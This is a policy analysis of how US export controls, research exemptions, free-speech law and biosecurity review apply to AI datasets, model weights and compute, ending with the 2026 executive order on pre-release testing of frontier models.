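Brockmann suggests applying the two design tests to AI by looking at each stage of development for evidence of whether the developers were working towards a listed item. Developers first decide what a model is for, then prepare the data, choose a learning method and the classifiers that will sort the model's inputs into categories, and train the model. He intends this method to supplement an ordinary assessment of the export.

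Suppose a company invents a faster version of gradient descent. If it publishes the method, the officer can normally stop at the first test. If it keeps the method secret, the method is probably technology subject to the EAR. But according to SIPRI's analysis, a method with so many applications usually won't be "required" for any listed item, even if the company uses it to train a controlled model. It would normally be EAR99, and the company would still have to check the recipient and the use. The classification could change if the company had devised the method specifically to fit a recognition model onto a missile's small processor.

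The second example is a set of thermal images of armoured vehicles. A defence contractor has labelled each image with the vehicle's type and weak points, and plans to use the images to train a guided missile's targeting system. The labels make the purpose obvious. If the missile is on the Munitions List, the data probably falls under the State Department's rules. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, the officer would look at ML22, the munitions entry for technology. Brockmann points out that many arms producers prepare or commission their own datasets, which makes cases like this easier to classify.

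The case is harder if the images come from a university that collected them to monitor ceasefires and labelled them only "tank", "lorry" or "ambulance", and the contractor asks for an unpublished copy. Neither Brockmann's method nor the American definition of "required" settles it. The university had no military product in mind, which counts in its favour under Brockmann's method. But the American test depends on what the information contributes to the listed item, and the dataset might noticeably improve the missile's aim. If five other datasets would have worked just as well, though, it is hard to call this one "peculiarly responsible".

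Unlabelled raw images are even harder to classify. Brockmann judges what a dataset is for mainly by how it was prepared, and he acknowledges that some learning methods use large amounts of unlabelled data. An officer could reasonably argue that a raw archive isn't necessary for making or operating anything in particular, so it isn't technology and the EAR wouldn't cover it, even if the recipient were on the Entity List. A stricter officer could reply that the archive is necessary for developing the model.

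The third example, the model that the contractor trains on its own labelled images, is the clearest of the four. The contractor set out to build part of a weapon, chose the data for it, and trained the model to perform the weapon's function. The model almost certainly needs a licence, whether an officer classifies it as software under ML21 or technology under ML22.

Many developers would instead start from an open-weight vision model and fine-tune it on a few thousand thermal images. The public model stays outside the rules, but the fine-tuned copy looks like software "modified" for a listed item. If the officer treats the weights as technology, only the "required" portion is controlled. That portion is hard to identify because fine-tuning often changes numbers throughout the file. It would be much easier for the officer to identify if the contractor kept its changes in a small separate file.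 The regulations don't specify how much fine-tuning turns a general model into a military one.

The last example is a general language model whose weights the developer keeps private. The developer wanted it to do almost anything and trained it on a huge range of text, with no listed product in mind. Every stage points away from control, and if the weights are software, the general-purpose release probably applies. The model might be able to write code for a missile, but that ability alone probably does not make it controlled, just as the ability to send a signal does not make the garage door opener controlled.

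If the weights are technology, the developer has a weaker case against control. The general-purpose release covers software and parts but not technology, and BIS accepts that several products can share the same "required" technology. Someone could argue that a very capable general model is "required" because it is what allows engineers to push a listed component past its threshold. This argument seems weak because the model is more like a tool than like information about the component, and any controlled information in its answers is a separate problem. But the argument becomes more plausible as models do more of the engineering.

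Brockmann objects to stretching the rules this far because controls on every widely applicable model and dataset would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. He suggests that governments publish guidance on how they read the two tests and add control-list entries for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, with parameters for the related data and models. Such entries would help with the fine-tuned vision model more than with the language model, whose possible uses are too varied to list.

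### ECCN 4E091 and the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration avoided these arguments by adding model weights to the list directly. Its AI Diffusion Rule mostly created a worldwide licensing system for chips, but it also added ECCN 4E091. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), this entry covered the parameters, meaning any values learned in training, of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The operation count included later training such as fine-tuning.

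A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach the threshold. Ten thousand of them running at perfect efficiency would need about 116 days.

The letter E meant that BIS treated these weights as technology rather than software, so the deemed export rule could apply to them. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted deemed exports to permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom (text reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025).

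Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the entry as covering only closed weights, so open-weight models were exempt. A closed model was also exempt if it was trained with less computing power than developers would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks.

This second exemption meant that the threshold could rise. Suppose matching the best open-weight model took 4 × 10^26 operations. A closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 would then be exempt, even though it was over the original threshold. BIS had a good reason for this, since requiring an export licence for a model weaker than one anyone can download achieves little. But the exemption wasn't limited to American publications, so a strong Chinese release could have loosened the American control.

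For weights that were still covered, the rule was strict:

- Exporters needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would presumptively refuse one if the recipient's headquarters were outside the United States and the 18 partners.
- Companies from those countries could use an exception if they kept the weights outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, in a facility that met security conditions.
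- The rule also covered weights produced abroad in facilities equipped with specified advanced chips, including versions that someone had later fine-tuned or compressed.

The unusually specific security conditions required the weights to be on dedicated devices that no other organisation used, and operators had to limit how fast information could leave through each interface. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow, carefully reviewed API.

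Under the rule, a developer would have needed a licence to send the weights of its best model to one company in Brazil, and BIS would probably have refused. But it could have posted the same weights online for everyone, because the rule didn't apply to intentional publication.

The entry also based its threshold on the computation used to train a model rather than on what the model could do. A developer that found a way to train a very capable model with less computation could have stayed below the threshold.

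### When the rule ended

Sources give different dates for the end of the AI Diffusion Rule because BIS stopped supporting it long before removing it from the regulations.

| Date | What BIS did | Legal position of ECCN 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | Put the rule into effect | In the regulations, but exporters had 120 days from publication before most of them had to comply |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it | Still in the regulations; the general compliance date of 15 May passed without enforcement |
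| 19 November 2026 | Published the rule that rescinded it | Removed from the regulations |

The January date comes from the BIS (2025) entry in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The compliance date appears in Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, but did not formalise the rescission until November 2026. For those 18 months, the law still required a licence, although BIS had promised not to insist on one. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives both dates and states that BIS never enforced the rule.

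The period in between was more confusing for chip exporters than for AI developers. Morrison Foerster notes that parts of the rule had put earlier BIS guidance into law, and it was unclear whether those parts still applied. The November rule kept some of the earlier rule's provisions, including the worldwide reach of American controls over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, and an exception for chip manufacturing. It removed 4E091 without creating another entry for model weights.

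### What the November 2026 rule controls

The new rule focuses on the computing power that developers need to train and run models. Chinese companies already had difficulty buying the most advanced American chips, even for use outside China, but they could rent time on the same chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre.

This was legal largely because of BIS's earlier position. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud wasn't subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley Rein thinks the new rule substantially narrows the old position without abandoning it. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule also contains contestable claims about whether some earlier data centre arrangements were legal.

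The rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS will consider each application on its merits. The rule still doesn't treat renting out computing power as an export in itself.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip power. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 of them. That is far too few to train a leading model quickly but plenty for smaller ones. The rule adds up the chips in data centres that share resources as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among several buildings.

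Morrison Foerster points out that the control also applies when a data centre changes its customers. If an operator bought chips for a local bank and later offers the capacity to a Chinese AI company, it may need a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence if they want to continue. Commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show people, are exempt because BIS doesn't consider them the same security threat.

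The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent can still receive chips there without a licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced presumptive refusal with case-by-case review, subject to conditions. A Chinese developer might therefore get a licence for its own chips while its cloud provider in Singapore is also applying for one.

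The November rule can make it harder for a Chinese company to train a model, but it doesn't put the finished weights on the control list. Under 4E091, BIS could have claimed authority over a sufficiently large closed model trained abroad on advanced American chips, and required a licence to move its weights to another country. Without that entry, BIS would need another basis for controlling such weights, such as the recipient, the intended use or a connection to a listed item.

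## Why published research is mostly exempt from export control

Most openly published AI research is not subject to export regulations, mainly because of two American exemptions. An export officer tests whether the regulations apply before checking any control list, so most of this research is never checked against one. One exemption covers published information and software, and the other covers the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Neither depends on how the work could be used, so a paper on sorting holiday photographs and a paper on finding flaws in software get the same treatment if both teams publish openly.

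### What counts as published

Under section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, BIS treats unclassified technology or software as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Books in public libraries, files on public websites and talks at open conferences all qualify. According to the University of California's *Identify and Safeguard Controlled Information*, a conference is open if any technically qualified person can attend and take notes, even if the organisers charge a reasonable fee.

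The exemption also covers work on its way to publication. Authors who intend to make a manuscript, dataset or algorithm public once it is accepted can send it to foreign co-authors, editors, reviewers or conference organisers, and to other researchers doing fundamental research. The work probably stays exempt even if it is later rejected, since the exemption depends on what the authors intended when they sent it.

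BIS keeps two kinds of published material under the regulations. The first is encryption software, some of which stays controlled unless its source code meets further conditions. A printed book of encryption source code is exempt, but the same code in electronic form may not be. The second is a file posted online that is ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to make a firearm or its frame or receiver.

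### What counts as fundamental research

Section 734.8 exempts technology and software that come out of research in science, engineering or mathematics if the researchers intend to publish them. The research must be of a kind whose results people ordinarily publish and share broadly, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

This exclusion matters most during a project, before anything is public. A professor can explain unpublished training code to a foreign doctoral student without a licence because the group plans to release the code with its paper. Companies can also rely on the exclusion, although few leading AI developers intend to publish everything they learn from training a model.

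Researchers can also lose the exclusion if they decide not to publish after all. Once a company decides to keep a result proprietary, that result becomes subject to the regulations. Conversely, restricted results can qualify for the exclusion once every restriction has expired or been removed.

### Where the exemptions come from

The American definition of fundamental research goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The Reagan administration worried that Eastern Bloc countries were acquiring American technology for their militaries. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by former Cornell president Dale Corson, had found that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication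 had contributed little.

The directive therefore made it national policy to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded research, the agency awarding the grant was supposed to classify the work, and to decide this before making the award. This left little room for research that was unclassified but still restricted.

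The directive made an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". This could be a large exception, since Congress can pass a statute on almost anything and export control itself rests on statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that academics greeted the directive with relief, but it warned that a careful reading of the text and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole.

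The Energy Department's Risk Matrix restricts some unclassified research, which is in tension with the 1985 directive. However, the department cites a statute for its list of countries of risk. It could also argue that red topics are too close to commercial use to be fundamental research, which the directive distinguishes from industrial development and production.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use lists have similar exemptions in their general notes. The technology note exempts basic scientific research, anything in the public domain, and the minimum information needed for a patent application. "Public domain" here means available without restrictions on further dissemination, not free of copyright. The software note also exempts public-domain programs and many programs sold to the general public in shops, but it has no exemption for basic research.

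Wassenaar members define basic research as work done mainly to acquire new knowledge of fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. The American exclusion depends on openness rather than purpose, so it also covers a lot of applied work. Suppose a university team is writing drone navigation software that is on the control list, and plans to publish it. In the United States, the team could probably show its draft code to a foreign colleague, but in a country that follows the Wassenaar wording closely, it might need a licence to do so until the code was public.

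### How a project loses the exclusion

Researchers usually lose the fundamental research exclusion through the contracts they sign. If a sponsor can decide whether the results are published, the work no longer counts as fundamental research, even if the sponsor has never refused permission. Limits on who can take part can also rule out the exclusion. Berkeley Lab tells its researchers that they can't use it if they have accepted citizenship-based restrictions on the research team.

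The contract can be informal. The University of California forbids employees from agreeing to such restrictions in written or verbal side agreements. A professor who assures a company over lunch that no Chinese students will work on its project could create a problem for the whole group.

The exclusion doesn't cover unpublished material that a team receives from others in order to do its research. Suppose a chip company gives a university team an unpublished technical manual under a non-disclosure agreement, so that the team can make its training code run faster. If the manual contains controlled technology, showing it to a foreign student may require a licence. The exclusion can still cover the team's own code, provided that the team is free to publish it and doesn't reveal the manual's contents.

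Berkeley Lab accepts inputs with a classification above EAR99, the label for unlisted items, only under a technology control plan. The plan identifies the controlled material and the person responsible for it, and keeps the material separate from the fundamental research. Without that separation, a student could learn the contents of a controlled manual from a comment in the code.

If a team's research loses the exclusion, the export officer has to go on to the remaining tests to determine whether the team needs a licence. Much AI work would turn out to be EAR99, which the team can share with most people in most countries after checking their names against the restricted party lists.

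### Which reviews leave it intact

BIS allows some reviews of a paper before publication without affecting the exclusion. A sponsor can review the paper solely to check that it doesn't give away proprietary information the sponsor supplied. A review solely to check that publication won't compromise patent rights is also allowed, as long as it causes only a temporary delay.

The rule for government scientists is looser. Federal agencies and Federally Funded Research and Development Centers, which include nearly all the Energy Department's laboratories, can review their own scientists' work under any appropriate system they devise. Researchers elsewhere can volunteer for a government review and keep the exclusion if they release the work in line with the outcome.

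This makes the holds on red-graded work at the national laboratories easier to judge, although the export regulations don't mention the Risk Matrix. The laboratory's approval of the manuscript and the temporary marking on the manuscript before approval both fit the rule for government scientists. Notifying the funding office shouldn't matter either, because the office has no explicit veto.

The limits on who can work on a red topic are harder to reconcile with the exclusion. BIS's examples of specific national security controls include limits on sharing information with non-citizens "or other categories of persons" before publication, and on letting them take part in the research. Government-funded research under such a control qualifies for the exclusion only when the team has satisfied all the controls and is free to publish. A red project therefore probably doesn't qualify while the access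 limits apply, and qualifies again when the laboratory approves the results for release.

An export officer would be taking a risk by assuming that the matrix protects economic competitiveness and isn't meant to overlap with national security controls. The Energy Department could draw that distinction, but it also defines red topics by the harm they could do to "critical national interests", and its counterintelligence office vets the people who want access.

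The looser rule covers only scientists who work for an agency or a research centre of this kind, not their university partners. A professor who joins a red project and accepts the laboratory's right to withhold the joint paper has accepted a restriction on publication.

### Preprints, code and weights

In the simplest case, a preprint is exempt once it is on a public server, because anyone can read it there. But the exemption covers only what the paper contains. If a company's paper describes its model's architecture but leaves out the training recipe, the recipe remains subject to the regulations, and an engineer who explains it to a foreign visitor after a conference talk may be making a deemed export.

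Code in a public repository is exempt for the same reason, unless it falls under the encryption exception. Code in a private repository that foreign collaborators can open is unpublished, so the team would need to rely on the fundamental research exclusion instead. A written plan to release the code would help.

The regulations don't mention model weights, but this hardly matters if the developer posts them for everyone, since the exemption for published material covers both technology and software. The licence could matter more, because a developer who makes users promise not to pass the weights on has a much weaker claim to have published them. A ban on certain uses, such as surveillance, is less of a concern because it doesn't obviously restrict "further dissemination".

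Weights shared only with chosen partners aren't published. They can still qualify as fundamental research if they came from an open project and the developer plans to post them later, perhaps after the partners have tested them. If the tests go badly and the developer decides not to post them, the weights become subject to the regulations. Withholding weights purely for safety can therefore create export obligations that publishing them would have avoided. But the control list no longer has an entry for model weights, so the developer would often only need to check who the partners are and how they plan to use the weights.

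If the partners only use the model over the internet, it is doubtful that the developer has released any technology. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, BIS has traditionally applied the term "release" to handing over something like source code, which users of a hosted model never see.

### Are code and weights speech?

Even if BIS wanted to narrow the exemptions, the First Amendment's protection of free speech might prevent it. This argument dates from the 1990s, when the American government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had written an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project and wanted to publish the source code and a paper about it. He sued over the requirement to get a licence first. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts his argument that the law left him unable to teach his own algorithm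 or present it at conferences.

In *Bernstein*, a federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code was speech, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals agreed in 1999. The panel found that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that forces people to get permission before they speak. Its ruling covered source code, which programmers use to explain ideas to one another, but not all software. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing. Mark and Scher therefore caution that *Bernstein* isn't binding precedent. In 2000, the Sixth Circuit also held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it accepted that the code's function is relevant to how far the government can regulate it.

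The case against treating weights as speech starts from this difference between explaining and doing. An essay in the legal publication Lawfare argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights only instruct a machine. Nobody can learn what a model's developers think by reading a file of several hundred billion numbers. *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024), a law review article, adds an argument about the text that models produce. It compares a model's developers to parents, whose child's remarks aren't the parents' own expression.

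On the other side, a different essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech", because they are made of human expression and they model expressive activity. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason for a restriction and to keep it as narrow as possible. A related argument is that a rule against sharing model weights would interfere with scientific exchange, much as the encryption rules did in Bernstein's case. Researchers publish weights so that others can check their results, and some study the weights directly to learn how a model works.

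The scientific argument is fairly persuasive for a small model that a university posts alongside a paper, but less so for a large commercial model that most people download only to use. Biologists also exchange cell samples and learn from them, but that doesn't make the cells speech. The argument from human expression doesn't obviously apply to a model that predicts the shapes of proteins.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It describes general AI systems as tools that people can use for expression. Such tools get some First Amendment protection, but less than speech itself. Courts would still strike down a law that stopped AI systems from criticising the government, but a law aimed at a model's ability to design weapons would have a better chance of being upheld.

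Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. In their view, if the government classified research findings to stop scientists publishing them, courts would presume this unconstitutional unless the findings posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think a licensing system for releasing models would be easier to defend, even if models were speech, provided it had enough procedural safeguards. They expect that agencies would need new legislation from Congress for either approach. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

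In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that nobody yet knows whether weights are speech, but proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for them. This seems sensible, because the protections might allow the system to survive whichever way the courts decide. Without them, it could be struck down after years of litigation.

The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court to justify refusing it, and the court must rule promptly. In export licensing, by contrast, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most BIS decisions from the ordinary process for challenging federal agencies in court, though people can still bring constitutional claims.

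Vagle's proposal is also timely because the Trump administration already has what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. Conner noted in October that the administration hadn't published the framework, so it was unclear even which models it covered. Developers can't easily tell whether the licensing system has adequate safeguards if they can't read its rules.

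### One foreign colleague or everyone

Under these rules, releasing a model publicly can involve less export control than sending it to one person. Suppose an American company wants to send private weights to a researcher at Sichuan University. Berkeley Lab mentions the university's staff as an example of people who may be barred from receiving even EAR99 technology, so the company would probably need a licence. If the company posts the weights on a public website instead, the researcher can download the same file.

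Publication doesn't remove every restriction. The University of California warns that sharing even public information can require a licence if it helps a foreign military or supports work on biological weapons. The company could post the model, but should still talk to a lawyer before helping a foreign air force install it.

There are good reasons to accept this odd result. Once a file is public, requiring a licence to email it to one person achieves almost nothing. Controlling publication would mean reviewing a large amount of harmless research to find the few dangerous releases, and the courts might object. Openness also has benefits, and the civil liberties group CDT (2024) expected a wide range of them from open models, mainly by analogy with open-source software.

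American rules also have little effect on models that other countries release. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading ones were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If the United States stopped its developers from posting weights, foreign users would still have models nearly as good. Hedlin would rather the United States develop safer open-weight models itself.

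The main objection is that the 1985 policy, NSDD-189, was designed for papers. A Soviet engineer who read an American article still needed a laboratory, materials and probably several years to make use of it. Someone who downloads model weights gets the finished product. NSDD-189 separated research from production and the use of products. The exemption for published material doesn't, so a company can train a model in secret and take it outside the regulations by posting the weights.

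Critics can also object that the exemption makes the less careful choice easier. A company that shares a model with five partners has to screen them and perhaps apply for licences, while a company that posts the same model publicly has no recipients to screen. Few companies would give away an expensive model just to avoid paperwork, but the extra work could sway a university team that is undecided between a gated release and an open one.

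Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls on open-weight models can work only at the right chokepoints. For an American model, the obvious chokepoint is just before the developer posts the file, but that is where the exemption leaves BIS the least authority.

BIS already controls gun files that are ready for a machine to use, even after someone has posted them online. It could write a similar exception to the exemption for published research, covering the weights of especially dangerous models. Weights resemble gun files in that a computer can run them without anyone having to understand them. But a general model has thousands of uses rather than one obvious purpose, so BIS would first need a reliable way to decide which models were dangerous enough to control.

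## How dual-use risk is reviewed before papers, data and models are released

Export law does not restrict most openly published research, even when it could help someone do harm. In the United States, other reviewers have to identify that risk. Biologists go through a dual-use review when they apply for federal money, often years before they have a paper to publish. Developers of the most capable AI models may go through one shortly before launch, under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. The biology review has detailed public rules, but much of the AI review is secret.

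### The biology rules and what they replaced

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new properties, such as spreading more easily. It can help scientists prepare for natural outbreaks, but it could also cause an outbreak through a laboratory accident or misuse by a malicious reader. The US government issued policies on "dual use research of concern" in 2012 and 2014, and added guidance on potential pandemic pathogens in 2017. Critics thought these did little. The magazine Reason (2025) reported that the federal panel responsible for vetting the riskiest experiments reviewed only a handful of them.

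The Biden administration wrote a new policy in 2024, to take effect on 6 May 2025. That month, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research and told agencies to replace the 2024 policy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, universities had already prepared plans to comply with that policy.

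The replacement took more than a year. The White House approved the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines in two parts. First, research with a biological agent must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

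- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms
- weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". These can include information hazards, meaning harm that comes from what people learn. An experiment could therefore fall under the ban because of its results, even if nothing escapes from the laboratory.

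Agencies can still fund "potential" gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of these outcomes, but only after an independent review confirms that it isn't the banned kind. The test is whether relevant experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

The new policy covers any biological agent, whereas earlier ones relied on lists. The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) describes the result as "a single, clear standard" in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Some scientists disagree, including Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight. He thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to a Chinese report on the dispute, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). He has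 a point, since two careful committees could easily disagree about what is "non-trivial".

### How a proposal goes through review

Suppose a university virologist wants to find out which mutations would let a livestock virus escape a vaccine. The review would go roughly as follows:

1. Before applying for federal money, the virologist decides whether the work might meet the definition, and attests to the answer in writing. A designated university official certifies the application.
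2. If the answer may be yes, the virologist and a university committee of at least five qualified members write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, they write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk.
4. A single national review body examines both and sends the agency a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable.
5. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the plan becomes a condition of the grant, and the university committee checks at least once a year that the virologist is following it.

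The plan can require changes to the experiment itself, such as studying an isolated protein instead of the live virus. It can also require better cybersecurity, limit who enters the laboratory, restrict transfers of technology, or require the team to tell a journal about the risk before submitting a manuscript. If the work unexpectedly turns into dangerous gain-of-function research, the virologist must stop at once and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours.

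The review depends on the first answer, which researchers give about their own projects. Funding agencies are supposed to look for mistakes, and the national body may audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year, but it could audit almost none and still comply with the policy. The penalties are more of a deterrent, since a researcher or university that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for new life sciences funding for up to five years.

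The national body is also new. The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 (90 days) to establish it and until 17 November (120 days) to issue guidance to universities, though another passage allows 180 days for guidance, which would run to January 2027. NIH does not appear to have issued its guidance yet. It told researchers in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until it did. According to 虎嗅网, this affects 40 projects that the government paused in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

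### What happens before a paper comes out

The biology policy provides much less guidance on publication. It suggests that journal editors could consider a stricter review than ordinary peer review for risky manuscripts. Authors have to describe their precautions in a cover letter only if the journal asks. Universities must avoid publicly releasing information that compromises national security or the safety of research, but the policy doesn't explain how to recognise such information.

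The Energy Department's laboratories go further by checking finished work for protected content, though not for what a reader could do with it.

Withholding results can also bring research under export controls. If a funding agency required a biology team to withhold some results for security reasons, the team could lose the fundamental research exclusion and need a licence to show controlled technology to a foreign colleague. The policy does not change export regulations, so the two reviewers would have to notice this themselves.

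### AI models and datasets for biology

The U.S. Government policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, such as writing software, training a model or even designing a new biological agent on a computer, unless the project involves a country, institution or person of concern. The ban and the review apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent itself.

Suppose a federally funded team trains a model that designs viral proteins and posts the weights online. A second team uses it to design a more transmissible virus, then applies for a grant to build the virus. The ban would cover the second team's proposal but not the first team's release. The policy also would not stop a private company from building the same virus if neither the company nor the project received federal money. The government acknowledges that it would need further legislation to stop all such work.

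The policy has no separate rules for datasets. If a laboratory experiment produces sensitive data, a reviewer can examine the experiment and might restrict how the team shares its results. But a team that compiles measurements from published papers into training data has done only computational work, even though the dataset may be more useful to a model developer than any of the original papers.

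There is a reasonable case for limiting review to laboratory work. A digital design can't infect anyone, and including computational work would require reviewers to examine a large amount of ordinary bioinformatics. Evidence of the danger was also thin when the policy was drafted. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found a distinct lack of empirical studies on the biosecurity risks of AI biology tools.

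The weakness in this reasoning is that someone who neither made the model nor receives federal funding could build a dangerous design. A Federation of American Scientists workshop report (FAS, 2026) describes two ways AI could help such people. General language models can give less skilled people knowledge they lack, while specialised design tools may let experts do things they previously could not. The biology policy addresses neither when the developer releases the model. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) had proposed extending dual-use oversight to computational research and to private companies, and putting the most sensitive biological datasets under managed access. The drafters adopted neither idea for computational work in general.

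Under its new high-risk life sciences policy, the White House will convene a group of agencies to "monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes the group as a new oversight body, but the policy doesn't give it the power to review a particular model or delay its release.

Makers of synthetic DNA could stop some dangerous designs later by checking what customers order. But the federal screening policy applies only to federally funded science, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out. Nextgov reports that technology leaders including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed a letter asking lawmakers to make screening mandatory. If Congress required screening, the exemption for computational work would be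 easier to defend, because a dangerous design would still have to pass a supplier's screening.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos

Because no outside reviewer is in charge, a model's developer usually decides whether to withhold it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but didn't release it to the public, saying it posed too great a threat to cybersecurity. The newsletter post *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) traces the June executive order to this decision.

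Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its leading models, and in this case it also withheld hosted access from the public. It gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software first. This approach suits cybersecurity unusually well, because defenders who get a head start can fix flaws before attackers find them. It would be much less useful for a model that designs pathogens, because people can't be made immune to a new pathogen in a few weeks.

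The decision also rested entirely on Anthropic's own judgement. Another company with an equally capable model could have launched it the same day.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It allows the government 30 days to examine a model before release. An earlier draft, which the president declined to sign, would have allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

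The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects classified government networks, decides whether a model qualifies. The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, but doesn't need their agreement.

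Officials also had to design a voluntary framework that would let developers ask whether a model they are building is covered. Developers could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidential information and intellectual property. They could work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early, so that hospitals, banks and utilities, for example, could strengthen their defences.

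The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to these other trusted partners, not before the public release. The order sets no limit on the partner stage, so a developer could spend 30 days with the government and then several weeks with its partners before launching publicly.

The order also doesn't require a developer to do anything once the NSA director has designated its model. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The legal publication Just Security argues that the president would have needed an existing statute, or a new one from Congress, to create such a requirement. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government, so a developer couldn't use the 30-day limit to sue over a slow review.

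The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that because the threshold is secret, developers may not know in advance whether their model is covered, and outsiders won't get the usual chance to comment on the criteria. The firm also expects some foreign developers to hesitate before giving a model to an American intelligence agency.

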